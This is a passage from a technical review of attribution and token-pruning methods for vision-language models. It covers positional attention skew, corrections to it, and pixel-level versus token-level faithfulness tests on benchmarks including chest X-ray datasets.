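Giving the discarded tokens three or even eight layers to pass on their content didn't help. The routes that rollout counts through these layers exist, but they seem to have carried little that the model could use once the tokens were gone. This is a reason to distrust the extra credit that rollout gives early patches for indirect routes near the bottom of the decoder. The same reason doesn't apply to the layers above, where other studies found that the question's tokens take in evidence from the image.

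The experiment also does not remove the effects of encoder mixing. Any information about the top rows that the vision encoder had copied into the bottom tokens was still available in both runs. To exclude that information, a researcher would have to cover the top of the photograph before encoding it.

If the discarded content didn't move elsewhere in the decoder, most of the benchmarks can't have required it. Removing every visual token substantially lowered performance on all the non-localization tasks except VizWiz and AI2D, so most of them did require some of the image. A model can therefore do well on a benchmark that depends on vision even when the pruning map has missed most of the image. High accuracy after pruning is weak evidence that the map was right, unless the task requires detail from particular places.

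### The size of the skew and the effect of padding

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models*, measured how steeply attention rises along the image sequence in LLaVA-1.5. They fitted the curve

$$f(x) = \mu e^{\sigma x}$$

where *x* runs from 0 at the first visual token to 1 at the last. A flat curve has σ = 0, and the value at the end is e^σ times the value at the start. They fitted one curve to the average attention used by FastV and another to how often FastV kept a token at each position:

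| Benchmark | σ for attention | Last token ÷ first | σ for selection | Last token ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 2.56 | 12.9 |
| ScienceQA | 0.70 | 2.0 | 1.55 | 4.7 |
| POPE | 0.96 | 2.6 | 2.73 | 15.3 |
| MME | 0.80 | 2.2 | 2.07 | 7.9 |

Keeping only the top-ranked tokens turns a moderate skew in attention into a severe one, because a small difference in score can decide whether a token is kept or dropped entirely. Displaying only the brightest tenth of an attention map has the same effect. Keeping the full range of scores makes the skew look milder and makes it easier to recognise.

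The tilt hardly depends on the task. Luan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Cue Adaptive Visual Token Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models*, compared 1,000 samples from a captioning dataset and TextVQA and found almost the same average pattern at a given layer, with more attention at the end of the image. They report that the most-attended positions stay the same across layers, whereas Endo and colleagues found that the tilt faded with depth. The two groups used different models and statistics, so the curve is worth measuring at the layer a map comes from.

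Part of the apparent preference for the bottom comes from padding. Padding a landscape photograph to a square adds empty bands above and below it, and the lower band comes last in the image sequence. Zhao and colleagues found that padded areas in LLaVA-1.5 often behave as attention sinks. Filling these areas with the average colour, a constant or random values made little difference. Mirroring the photograph into the bands moved the sinks to structured background areas, but barely improved pruning.

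They then corrected FastV for position, which raised its average score on three benchmarks from 62.0 to 64.0. Setting the attention on padding to zero instead raised it to 64.2, and doing both raised it to 64.6. The separate gains add up to 4.2 points but the combined gain is only 2.6, so the two corrections partly remove the same wrongly favoured tokens. A researcher who fits a position curve without excluding the padding will attribute some of the padding's effect to position.

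Removing padded tokens from an attribution map is usually sensible, but the vision encoder may store information about the real scene in them, as it does in some background patches. If padded tokens receive a large share of the attribution, it's better to report that share than to leave it out and rescale the remaining scores.

Pathak and Han (2026), in *ASAP*, also blame RoPE's decay. Their main evidence for the skew is an example in which FastV keeps the bottom of a car park and misses a distant third car, and they give no average position. Their remedy relaxes the causal mask among visual tokens when ranking them. If token *i* comes before token *j*, the mask lets *i* attend to *j* at a reduced strength:

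$$M_{ij} = \ln \lambda_j$$

Adding this term before the softmax multiplies the unnormalised attention weight by λ*ⱼ*. With λ*ⱼ* = 0.5, a later token counts half as much as it would with no mask. Tokens that match the other visual tokens well get a larger λ*ⱼ*.

On LLaVA-1.5 with about 128 tokens kept, this ranking raised TextVQA accuracy from 53.05 to 56.28 and the MME score from 1,283 to 1,375. The complete method also merges similar tokens, which brought the scores to 57.41 and 1,472. With 640 of up to 2,880 tokens kept, it preserved 99.0% of LLaVA-NeXT's performance, compared with 96.4% for FastV.

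The improvement is useful for pruning, but it is weak evidence about whether RoPE caused the skew. The last text token could already attend to every patch, and relaxing the mask doesn't change its distance from any of them. The method uses relations among the visual tokens to identify the important ones, so it could help even if RoPE had no decay.

### Two-dimensional positions and two-way attention

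*MCA-LLaVA* (2025) criticises RoPE's raster distances for ignoring rows and columns. Recent Qwen models replace them with multimodal RoPE (MRoPE), which gives each token separate time, height and width coordinates and assigns some of the rotating pairs to each coordinate. All patches in an image share a time coordinate. A text token has the same number for all three coordinates, and text after an image continues the numbering from the image's largest coordinate.

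This should change the skew's shape and reduce its size. Suppose a 24 by 24 grid starts at zero on both image axes, so the next text token is at position 24 on each. The top-left patch is then 24 steps from that token in both height and width, and the bottom-right patch is one step away in both. One-dimensional RoPE would put them 576 steps and 1 step away. Any decay with distance under MRoPE would favour the bottom-right corner, and the right side would gain as much as the bottom, whereas decay under one-dimensional RoPE would follow raster order.

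Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models need these differences. During each run of Qwen3-VL, they gave all patches the same coordinates for attention between text and image, but kept the real coordinates for attention between patches. They also tried the reverse. The table shows the percentage of described objects that the model located with an overlap of at least 0.5:

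| Model size | Original | No patch positions between text and image | No patch positions between patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 82.4 | 82.5 | 18.5 |
| 4B | 87.1 | 87.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B | 86.1 | 86.1 | 5.3 |

Removing the patches' positions from text-to-image attention in Qwen3-VL changed average scores on general benchmarks by at most 0.4 points. The model therefore seems to get almost nothing useful from that positional preference, and an attention map that removes it should lose little evidence. The experiment is more informative for attribution than a corrected ranking, because it changes the attention the model uses and then checks the answer. It doesn't measure how strong the skew was before the change, and the result may not hold for models with one-dimensional RoPE.

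In Gemma 3, two-way attention among image tokens should remove rollout's drift toward early patches within the image. But the last text token's direct attention depends on distance, so maps of it could still favour the bottom. Measuring the average attended position in Gemma 3 and PaliGemma would test this.

For prompts with several images, *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested a blend of causal and two-way attention between images, leaving the mask on text unchanged. This made accuracy more even across image positions and improved reasoning at most of them. The paper concludes that causal attention between images is the main cause of the unevenness. These results concern the order of whole images and may not apply to the order of rows within one image.

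### Corrections and the evidence they can erase

Most corrections assume that the attention on token *i* is a product of a positional factor and a content factor:

$$a_i = b_i\,c_i$$

The goal is to estimate *b* and divide by it. This works only if the estimate excludes real evidence, which is difficult because objects in photographs are not placed at random. *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021) shows that objects in COCO cluster in the middle and seldom appear near the edges. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) uses the term "photographer bias" for the habit of placing objects of interest near the centre.

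Zhao and colleagues compared several corrections on LLaVA-1.5, keeping 128 tokens and averaging over ten benchmarks:

| Ranking | Average score |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected attention | 59.6 |
| Attention without RoPE | 58.4 |
| Divided by the average attention map | 59.8 |
| Divided by the fitted curve | 61.7 |
| Divided by the fitted curve, padding set to zero | 62.5 |
| No pruning | 63.1 |

**Ranking without RoPE** removes the direct effect of distance at one layer, but not attention sinks, padding, or any positional effects that earlier layers have added to the tokens' vectors. That may be why it failed here after helping Endo and colleagues, although the models and benchmarks also differed. The resulting map is also flawed as an explanation because it shows attention weights that the model never used. The model learned its queries and keys with rotation, and some heads may use the rotation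 to find a place named in the question, such as the bottom-left corner. Removing it could erase the evidence that they do.

**Dividing by an average map** removes everything that recurs at the same position, including real evidence. Suppose a model has no positional skew, but the evidence in a collection of photographs is on average twice as strong in the centre as at the edge. The average map will then be twice as high in the centre. If a central patch should score 4 and an edge patch 3, division changes their ratio from 4:3 to 2:3 and ranks the edge patch first. *D2Pruner* has this weakness because it divides by the average attention over 1,000 COCO images, with a prompt to describe the picture. But its method can correct InternVL's skew towards the edges, which a steadily rising curve can't represent.

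**Dividing by a fitted curve** avoids much of this problem, because an exponential has no peak in the middle and so can't fit a preference for central objects. Zhao and colleagues attribute the curve's advantage over the average map to lower noise, but its shape may be another reason. The curve can still fit real differences between top and bottom. If the top of most photographs is sky, part of the measured slope comes from what the images show.

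One way to separate the effects of position and content would be to fit the curve on upside-down copies of the images as well. If position contributes a slope of 0.8 and content adds 0.1, the original images give a slope of 0.9 and the upside-down ones give 0.7. Averaging the two recovers position's contribution of 0.8, as long as turning the images upside down doesn't otherwise change how the model attends to them.

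**A central mask** makes a stronger assumption. Luan and colleagues multiply attention by a Gaussian centred on the image, since photographs usually have their key content there. This can lower the scores of real evidence near the edges. It also doesn't fully remove the tilt, and the map looks balanced mainly because it takes on the mask's shape. Multiplying an exponential with slope σ by a Gaussian of width *s* gives another Gaussian with its peak σ*s*² below the centre. With σ = 0.91 and a width of a quarter of the image's height, the peak is 56% of the way down.

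In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang and colleagues **divide the attention map for a question by the map for a generic instruction**, "Write a general description of the image," using the same image for both. This cancels positional skew, padding and sinks to the extent that they are the same for both prompts. On TextVQA, they compared the resulting values inside the box containing the answer with the average for boxes of the same size. The values in the answer box were well above that average in most layers of all four models, even for questions that the models answered wrongly.

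The correction also cancels evidence that a general description would use. If a dog fills the picture and the question asks what animal it is, the dog's patches may receive equal attention under both prompts and get a ratio of one. A patch whose attention rises from 0.001 to 0.003 gets a ratio of three, although it may have contributed almost nothing to the answer. The corrected map shows where the question changed attention, so it suits questions about small details better than questions about the main subject.

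**Flipping the image** estimates the positional factor from the same content in two places. A horizontal flip keeps each patch in its row, so it can't correct a preference for the bottom. That requires a vertical flip, after which we turn the second map back over and combine it with the first. If the positional factor is the fitted exponential, the geometric mean cancels it exactly:

$$\sqrt{b(x)\,b(1-x)} = \mu e^{\sigma/2}$$

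The result is the same at every height. An ordinary average leaves a small error, with the top and bottom about 11% higher than the middle when σ = 0.91. Neither average removes a preference that is already symmetric, such as InternVL's preference for the edges.

Flipping an image can change its meaning. Upside-down text is hard to read, and a question about what is above something else gets a different answer. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) shows that such answers depend closely on position. Mirroring only the encoder's horizontal position codes, with every pixel unchanged, produced the flipped image's answer to most left-right questions. When the image was also flipped, mirroring the codes moved Qwen2.5-VL-7B away from the flipped image's answer on 84.1% of the questions. Combining the two maps for such questions would mix explanations of two different answers.

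Positional bias is easier to isolate when a prompt contains several images, because reordering them leaves each one intact. *Logit-Attention Divergence* (2026) cycles the images through every position and averages the attention to estimate the model's positional bias. A single photograph can be shifted around a larger plain canvas in a similar way, though the added area can create new attention sinks.

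## What tests of the maps have found

Deleting visual tokens tests a token-level map, while deleting pixels tests a pixel-level map. In the earlier two-patch example, deleting the token at position 1 lowers the answer's score more than deleting the other token, but among patches, deleting the one at position 2 lowers it more. Each map therefore does better on the test at its own level. Scoring a token-level map by deleting pixels also tests the assumption that the encoder mixes negligible information between positions.

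Most such tests remove or restore parts of the image in steps. For the deletion score, researchers remove the highest-scored parts first, plot the answer's probability after each step, and take the area under the curve, with a lower score being better. For the insertion score, they start from a blurred or blank image and restore the parts in the same order, so a higher score is better. They usually rescale the probabilities so that the full image counts as 1 and the blurred image as 0.

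Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 with the full image and 0.2 with the blurred one. Blurring the half that a map ranks highest lowers the probability to 0.35, which rescales to 0.25. The deletion curve runs through 1, 0.25 and 0, and the area under it is 0.375. If keeping only that half unblurred gives 0.65, which rescales to 0.75, the insertion score is 0.625.

If the deletion and insertion tests replace missing parts in the same way, reversing a map's order swaps its two scores. A random order gets equal scores on average, because in both tests the model processes images with a random subset of parts intact, and the two curves are mirror images. An insertion score above the deletion score therefore means the map did better than chance.

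### Cropping where the map is brightest

In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang and colleagues used maps to choose which part of an image to enlarge. They slid square windows over the map, found the best position for each window size, and gave the model both the enlarged crop and the original image. They measured accuracy on TextVQA and on V\*, a set of 191 questions about small details in very large photographs.

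| Map used for the crop | LLaVA-1.5, TextVQA | LLaVA-1.5, V\* | InstructBLIP, TextVQA | InstructBLIP, V\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crop | 47.80 | 42.41 | 33.48 | 35.60 |
| Relative attention | 55.17 | 62.30 | 45.44 | 42.41 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 56.06 | 57.07 | 45.71 | 37.70 |
| Pixel gradient | 51.67 | 46.07 | 42.23 | 37.17 |

Relative attention is the attention map for the question divided by the map for a generic instruction. Like gradient-weighted attention, it scores the encoder's outputs, while the pixel gradient goes back to the image itself. The pixel-level map gave the smallest gain in every column, but this doesn't show which level is better, because the methods also differ in other ways. The pixel gradient is noisy and goes through an edge filter that the other maps don't use.

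The ranking of the methods on V\* also depends on how the researchers handle large images. For the figures above, they split each photograph into blocks, made a map for each block and joined the maps. Without the blocks, gradient-weighted attention did better than relative attention on LLaVA-1.5, at 49.74 against 47.64. On InstructBLIP, the pixel gradient and gradient-weighted attention tied at 42.41, ahead of relative attention at 38.74. Each question is worth about half a percentage point, so some of these differences amount to only a few questions.

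Higher accuracy after cropping shows that the crop helped the model on a second attempt, but a map is faithful only if it shows what produced the first answer. If the model misread a sign because it relied on a nearby logo, a faithful map would highlight the logo, and enlarging the logo might not help. A map that highlighted the sign would improve accuracy more, even if the sign had little effect on the original answer. This can easily happen in these experiments, since Zhang and colleagues found that attention concentrates on the right area even when the answer is wrong.

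Crops chosen without using the model's internals also raise accuracy. Zhang and colleagues chose the region with three outside vision tools, and LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA rose to between 48.55 and 49.42. Crops around the correct text, marked by people, helped much more, raising accuracy from 39.38 to 69.95 for text covering less than 0.5% of the image. Neither gain is evidence of how the model reached its first answer.

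The test is also too coarse to detect most encoder mixing. LLaVA-1.5's smallest window is 336 pixels wide, and the average TextVQA image is 954 by 818 pixels, so even this window covers about 14% of it. A map that is off by a patch or two will often produce almost the same crop.

### Optimising a mask over the pixels

Xing and colleagues make a pixel-level map by searching for the pixels that matter. A mask *M* has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, where 1 keeps the original pixel *I* and 0 replaces it with its blurred version *Ĩ*:

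$$\Phi(M) = I \odot M + \tilde I \odot (1-M)$$

If *f* is the log-probability of the words that depend on the image, the method adjusts the mask to minimise

$$f(\Phi(M)) - f(\Phi(1-M)) + g(M)$$

Minimising the first term favours masks for which blurring the selected area lowers the answer's score, and the second term favours masks for which the selected area alone keeps the score high. The penalty *g* keeps the area small and its edges smooth. It also includes a term that fades during the search and makes the search less likely to settle on a poor solution. In this formula, the important pixels are those where *M* is close to zero.

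The size of the highlighted area depends partly on the penalty. Suppose patch 1 contributes 0.6 to the score, patch 2 contributes 0.3 and patch 3 contributes nothing, and blurring a patch adds a penalty *c*. Blurring a patch also lowers the first two terms by twice its contribution, so the best mask blurs patch 1 if *c* is below 1.2 and patch 2 if *c* is below 0.6. With a penalty of 0.7, the map leaves out patch 2 even though it contributes a third of the score.

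Xing and colleagues compared the optimised mask with three other methods. One was Chefer's relevancy map, and another was iterated integrated attributions, a relative of integrated gradients. They removed and restored pixels, and scored only the words that depended on the image. Averaged over their four datasets, the results were:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 deletion | LLaVA-1.5 insertion | LLaVA-OneVision deletion | LLaVA-OneVision insertion |
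|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised mask | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Iterated integrated attributions | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Chefer's relevancy map | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The ranking of the rival methods changes with the model. On LLaVA-1.5, iterated integrated attributions ranks well ahead of Grad-CAM, and Chefer's map ranks last on both scores. On LLaVA-OneVision, Grad-CAM has the best deletion score of the three and Chefer's map has the best insertion score. A ranking on one model is therefore weak evidence of the ranking on another.

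Grad-CAM and Chefer's map did worse than a random order on LLaVA-1.5. Reversing Chefer's map would give a deletion score of 0.39 and an insertion score of 0.83, close to the best rival. The map must have consistently placed important pixels near the bottom of its ranking. Attention sinks in the background or an error in the code could cause this. Xing and colleagues don't say whether they took the rivals' maps at the decoder's input or inside the encoder, so it is hard to tell whether encoder mixing contributed.

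The mask has an advantage in this comparison because the search optimises nearly the same quantities that the test measures. The scores still provide some evidence, since blurring the selected pixels lowered the answer's probability. But they don't show that the mask would do equally well on a different kind of test. On MMVP, using a blank image instead of a blurred one lowered the insertion score from 0.81 to 0.64.

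The samples also favour clear results. Xing and colleagues kept only questions where the image clearly affected the answers of all the models, which left 35% of MMVP, 47% of MMStar and 34% of CV-Bench. This is sensible for studying where a model finds its evidence, but the scores don't apply to questions the model can answer largely from the text.

*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker results for what appears to be the same method. On MMVP with LLaVA-1.5, the method's insertion and deletion scores for whole sentences were 0.772 and 0.770, so the map did about as well as a random order. Counting only image-sensitive words gave 0.583 and 0.578. Xing and colleagues reported 0.81 and 0.37 on the same benchmark and model, but their rescaling and choice of questions probably explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues also describe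 the method as sensitive to its parameters.

Chen and colleagues' own method, EAGLE, divides the image into irregular regions and adds them to the map one at a time. It picks the region that best supports the answer when shown and whose removal weakens it most. EAGLE scored 0.687 for insertion and 0.503 for deletion on the image-sensitive words. Like the optimised mask, it searches for regions using criteria close to the final test. Ordering *n* regions takes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 evaluations, or 2,080 for 64 regions. The average time on this benchmark was 253 seconds, against 35 for the mask.

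### What the optimised masks suggest about the two stages

Xing and colleagues also used their maps to study which part of a model determines which areas of an image it uses as evidence. They compared LLaVA-OneVision models whose language decoders have 0.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, and Cambrian models of three sizes. They also compared models that share a decoder but have different vision encoders. The areas highlighted by the maps varied significantly with the vision architecture (*p* = 0.0008) but not with the size of the language model (*p* = 0.121).

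The test didn't reliably detect an effect of decoder size (*p* = 0.121), but decoder size may still have one. Xing and colleagues don't name the test or the measure of difference it used. The comparisons also don't isolate decoder size or encoder, because the three Cambrian sizes use decoders from different model families, and models with different encoders also process high-resolution images differently.

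Even so, the result matters for choosing between token-level and pixel-level maps. A token-level map traces the answer only as far as the encoder's output, so two models could have similar token-level maps while relying on different pixels. Differences in vision architecture would then appear only in the pixel-level maps. Comparing both maps for each model would show whether the differences Xing and colleagues found arise in the encoder or in how the decoder uses the tokens.

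Agreement with human attention doesn't show which maps are faithful. On a dataset of the image areas that people use to answer questions, the focus regions of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision overlapped with human attention by only about 1%, and the rank correlation was about −0.2 for both models. This could be because the models use different evidence from people, or because the optimised masks miss the evidence the models use.

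### Scoring VTRACE, rollout and AttnLRP by blurring pixels

VTRACE makes token-level maps, but Yuan and colleagues test them by changing pixels. At each step, they blur the image regions for the selected visual tokens and run the vision encoder again. A map therefore scores worse when a token's evidence came from other patches, which makes the test a useful check of whether such maps are accurate when laid over the photograph.

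VTRACE first calculates how strongly each token contributes directly to each later token. It divides these values by the largest of them to get a matrix *Ŵ*, then adds up routes of every length:

$$R = \hat W + \hat W^2 + \hat W^3 + \cdots = (I-\hat W)^{-1} - I$$

The sum ends after a finite number of terms, because every step moves forward in the sequence. Suppose a patch has a direct link of 0.1 to the answer, 0.5 to one generated word and 0.4 to the next. The first word has a link of 0.2 to the second and 0.6 to the answer, and the second has a link of 1 to the answer. The patch's total is

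$$0.1 + 0.5\times0.6 + 0.4\times1 + 0.5\times0.2\times1 = 0.9$$

Yuan and colleagues measured how much of the answer's credit went to the image. The share was 0.7% when they counted only direct links, 6.2% when they included routes of up to eight steps, and 8.5% when they included all routes.

VTRACE then multiplies each token's outgoing total by one plus its incoming total from earlier tokens. This counts routes that pass through the token as well as those that start there, and it offsets much of the causal mask's bias toward early tokens. In the earlier example of four patches and one text token with uniform attention, the patches' outgoing totals are 2, 1, 0.6 and 0.4 if the links depend only on attention. After the multiplication, their scores are 2, 2, 1.8 and 1.6.

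The drawback is that a visual token can now get credit for evidence that entered the decoder through another token. If patch 2's token passes on information from patch 1's token, both patches get credit for it. This can help identify the tokens the answer depends on, but it makes it harder to tell from the map where the evidence came from.

The final step, modality calibration, uses the image's share *s* from the input-removal calculation in the section on relevance propagation. So that image and text tokens can share one ranking, it multiplies every image score by

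$$\lambda = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\text{total text score}}{\text{total image score}}$$

If the text scores total 40, the image scores total 20 and the image's share should be 37.5%, then *λ* is 1.2, which raises the image total to 24, or 37.5% of the new overall total of 64. Calibration multiplies every image score by the same factor, so it doesn't affect tests that rank only image tokens. When Yuan and colleagues ranked image and text tokens together, omitting calibration lowered insertion from 0.610 to 0.602 and raised deletion from 0.187 to 0.200.

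The image-only results for Qwen3-VL-8B are below, with insertion before deletion in each cell:

| Benchmark | Rollout | AttnLRP | VTRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 0.539 / 0.439 | 0.563 / 0.384 | 0.600 / 0.352 |
| MathVista | 0.584 / 0.394 | 0.599 / 0.358 | 0.662 / 0.311 |
| MMMU | 0.627 / 0.444 | 0.612 / 0.419 | 0.665 / 0.379 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.604 / 0.444 | 0.593 / 0.413 | 0.645 / 0.378 |
| MathVerse | 0.624 / 0.384 | 0.610 / 0.360 | 0.684 / 0.296 |
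| VisualPuzzles | 0.525 / 0.380 | 0.531 / 0.324 | 0.557 / 0.309 |

VTRACE has the best scores throughout. AttnLRP scores better than rollout on deletion on every benchmark, but on insertion each scores better on three. AttnLRP seems better than rollout at finding tokens whose removal damages the response, but not at finding a set of tokens that restores it.

Rollout does relatively better on InternVL3.5-8B. Averaged over the three benchmarks used for that model, Rollout's insertion score was 0.68, compared with 0.62 for AttnLRP and 0.70 for VTRACE. On VisualPuzzles, Rollout beat VTRACE on insertion, 0.622 to 0.617, though VTRACE was ahead on deletion. Rollout's simplifying assumptions evidently matter less in some models than in others.

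Yuan and colleagues rank tokens by the absolute size of their scores, so a token with strong negative relevance is removed early even though it counted against the response. This can put AttnLRP, whose scores can be negative, at a disadvantage to rollout and VTRACE, which give no negative scores. They also stop the deletion curve from rising and the insertion curve from falling, so even a random order can get an insertion score above its deletion score. The gap between the two scores is therefore not an exact comparison with chance.

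The test also measures the probability of a whole fixed response, including the model's written reasoning, which stays in place when the image is blurred. If that reasoning already mentions two dogs, the model can repeat "two" in its final answer without using the image again. The scores may therefore reflect the evidence for the first descriptions of the image more than the evidence for the final answer.

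For four MMStar questions, Yuan and colleagues compared the token-level maps with a pixel-level reference, which they made by blurring one patch at a time and measuring how far the response's probability fell. On two questions, VTRACE's top 20% of patches captured a larger share of the reference's total importance than the best rival's did (0.50 against 0.46, and 0.42 against 0.35). VTRACE tied on another question and did slightly worse on the last. Even in the best of these maps, the top 20% of patches missed about half of the importance measured by blurring. Encoder mixing and errors in tracing the decoder could both contribute to the mismatch. Blurring one patch at a time also tends to understate evidence that appears in several patches.

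### Chest X-rays with a verified region

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, built a test in which researchers know at least one region that affected the answer. They started with X-rays on which experts had marked abnormalities, and asked six models whether each abnormality was present. They kept a question for a given model only if it passed three checks:

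- The model answered correctly.
- Its answer changed when an image-editing model removed the abnormality from the marked region.
- Its answer stayed the same when they edited the rest of the image instead.

Between 1% and 20% of the questions passed, depending on the model, the dataset and whether the model answered directly or reasoned first. For direct answers, this left 1,880 samples. The checks show that the marked region was necessary for the answer under these edits, but the model may also have used other parts of the image.

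Xiong and colleagues converted each attribution map into boxes and compared them with the marked region. In the table, overlap is the shared area divided by the combined area, precision is the percentage of the boxes' area inside the marked region, and recall is the percentage of the region the boxes cover. The first three columns are for ImaGenome, the dataset with the largest regions, and the last is for VinDR-CXR, which has the smallest.

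| Method | Overlap | Precision | Recall | Overlap on VinDR-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 2.70 | 12.70 | 3.30 | 0.70 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 5.67 | 22.61 | 6.84 | 1.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.71 | 46.39 | 13.45 | 9.38 |
| Attention of one head | 15.87 | 48.17 | 19.12 | 6.93 |
| Occlusion | 22.16 | 60.25 | 36.72 | 13.62 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.47 | 44.81 | 80.62 | 8.53 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.24 | 39.25 | 99.90 | 7.73 |
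| MedFocus | 54.28 | 64.65 | 80.06 | 14.86 |

Gradient-weighted attention has the best overlap of the established methods on ImaGenome, at 39%, but only because its boxes cover almost the entire image. Its overlap and precision are nearly equal, as they are when a box contains the whole marked region. The 39% is therefore roughly the average share of the image that the marked regions occupy, and drawing a box around each entire X-ray would give about the same score without a model.

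This may be due to how the researchers drew the boxes. They kept only map values above the 90th percentile of the non-zero values and drew a box around each connected group of pixels. A thin line of bright pixels between opposite corners would produce a box covering the whole image, and a map with mostly equal values could do the same. Near-perfect recall is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the map before it was converted to boxes.

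The same threshold limits the overlap of compact maps. If the boxes cover a tenth of the image and lie within a region that covers 39% of it, the overlap is only about 25%. Occlusion blacks out small squares of pixels and measures the change in the answer. Its overlap was 22.16%, but it had the highest precision of the established methods, so its map is probably better than the overlap suggests.

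Xiong and colleagues tuned the threshold for three methods on separate questions. This raised overlap across all three datasets to 25.3% for the attention of one head, 25.8% for occlusion and 26.4% for integrated gradients. Gradient-weighted attention, whose boxes cover nearly the whole image, scores about 26.3% when the datasets are weighted by number of samples. Tuning therefore gave the three methods only about the same overlap as marking nearly the whole image, though the smaller boxes from occlusion and integrated gradients were more precise.

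Rollout's precision on ImaGenome, the share of its boxes' area inside the marked regions, was 12.7%, while randomly placed boxes would score about 39%. A drift toward the top-left corner could explain this, since that corner of an X-ray seldom contains the relevant anatomy. However, the averages combine different kinds of decoder, as the causal mask applies between image patches in Qwen2.5-VL but not in Gemma 3. Converting the maps to boxes also discards very small groups of pixels, and a sample left without any boxes might count as zero.

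The appendix leaves the level of several maps unclear. Occlusion changes pixels, and integrated gradients starts from a blank or average image, so both give pixel-level maps. Grad-CAM uses hidden vectors from whichever layer worked best on the tuning questions. Xiong and colleagues also chose the best layer or head for single-head attention, rollout and layer-wise relevance propagation, but they don't say whether it was in the vision encoder or the language decoder. We can infer little about AttnLRP from the poor result for relevance propagation, because they describe an older version that propagates relevance based on attention.

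The only results for competing methods on an individual model come from Lingshu-7B, a medical version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that the researchers tested separately. On ImaGenome, Grad-CAM's overlap was 8.87%, far below its average of 34.47% for the six main models. Occlusion scored 23.67%, close to its six-model average. The checks select different questions for each model, so the samples differ. Still, occlusion's stability makes sense because it changes the image directly and doesn't require choosing an inner layer.

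MedFocus, Xiong and colleagues' own method, also works on pixels. It locates 11 anatomical regions, blacks out the box around each one, and selects the region or pair of regions whose removal most reduces the response's probability. On a subset of the questions, blacking out the selected region lowered the average probability of the original answer to 0.22, compared with 0.57 for blacking out an area of the same size elsewhere. The selected regions therefore affected the answer beyond the damage that any black box does.

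MedFocus's lead in overlap is partly due to the shape of its regions. It takes its list of anatomical regions from ImaGenome, and its advantage over occlusion on that dataset is 32 percentage points. On VinDR-CXR, where the marked regions are much smaller, the advantage is about one point. MedFocus also did better on the medically trained models, with an overlap on ImaGenome of 60.38% for MedGemma 1.5 and 39.33% for the general-purpose Gemma 3 of the same size.

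### An experiment that would compare the two levels

None of these studies compares token-level and pixel-level maps made with the same method and model. Zhang and colleagues change the method along with the level. Yuan and colleagues compare token-level maps with a pixel-level reference, but they make the reference by blurring patches instead of tracing attention. Xing and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues don't give the level of every map.

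LLaVA-1.5 would suit a direct comparison of pixel and visual-token maps because each visual token corresponds to one image patch. A researcher could fix an answer and compute integrated gradients along a path from a blurred image to the photograph. Summing the pixel scores within each patch would give one map of 576 scores. Computing conductance at the visual tokens along the same path would give another with nearly the same total.

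The researcher would then run two deletion tests on each map. In one, they would blur patches of the image and rerun the encoder. In the other, they would leave the image unchanged and replace visual tokens with the vectors that the encoder produces at the same positions for the fully blurred image. Both tests would start from the intact photograph and end with the same blurred input to the decoder, so their scores would be comparable. The researcher would also repeat each test with random deletion orders, to measure chance performance, and with a map averaged over many photographs, to measure how much of the result comes from position alone.

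If each map scored better on the test at its own level, encoder mixing would be the likely reason, as in the two-patch example. If the maps scored equally on both tests, enlarging the token-level map to cover the photograph would be safe for that model and those questions. If the token-level map scored better even when the researcher blurred pixels, noise from tracing gradients through the encoder would probably reduce accuracy more than the extra stage improves it.

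With 20 steps per curve, running deletion and insertion for both maps and both tests would take 168 decoder runs per answer. Repeating the experiment with AttnLRP and rollout would show whether the result depends on the method. The questions should cover small objects and written text as well as large objects, because a one-patch shift in credit matters most when the evidence is only a patch or two wide.
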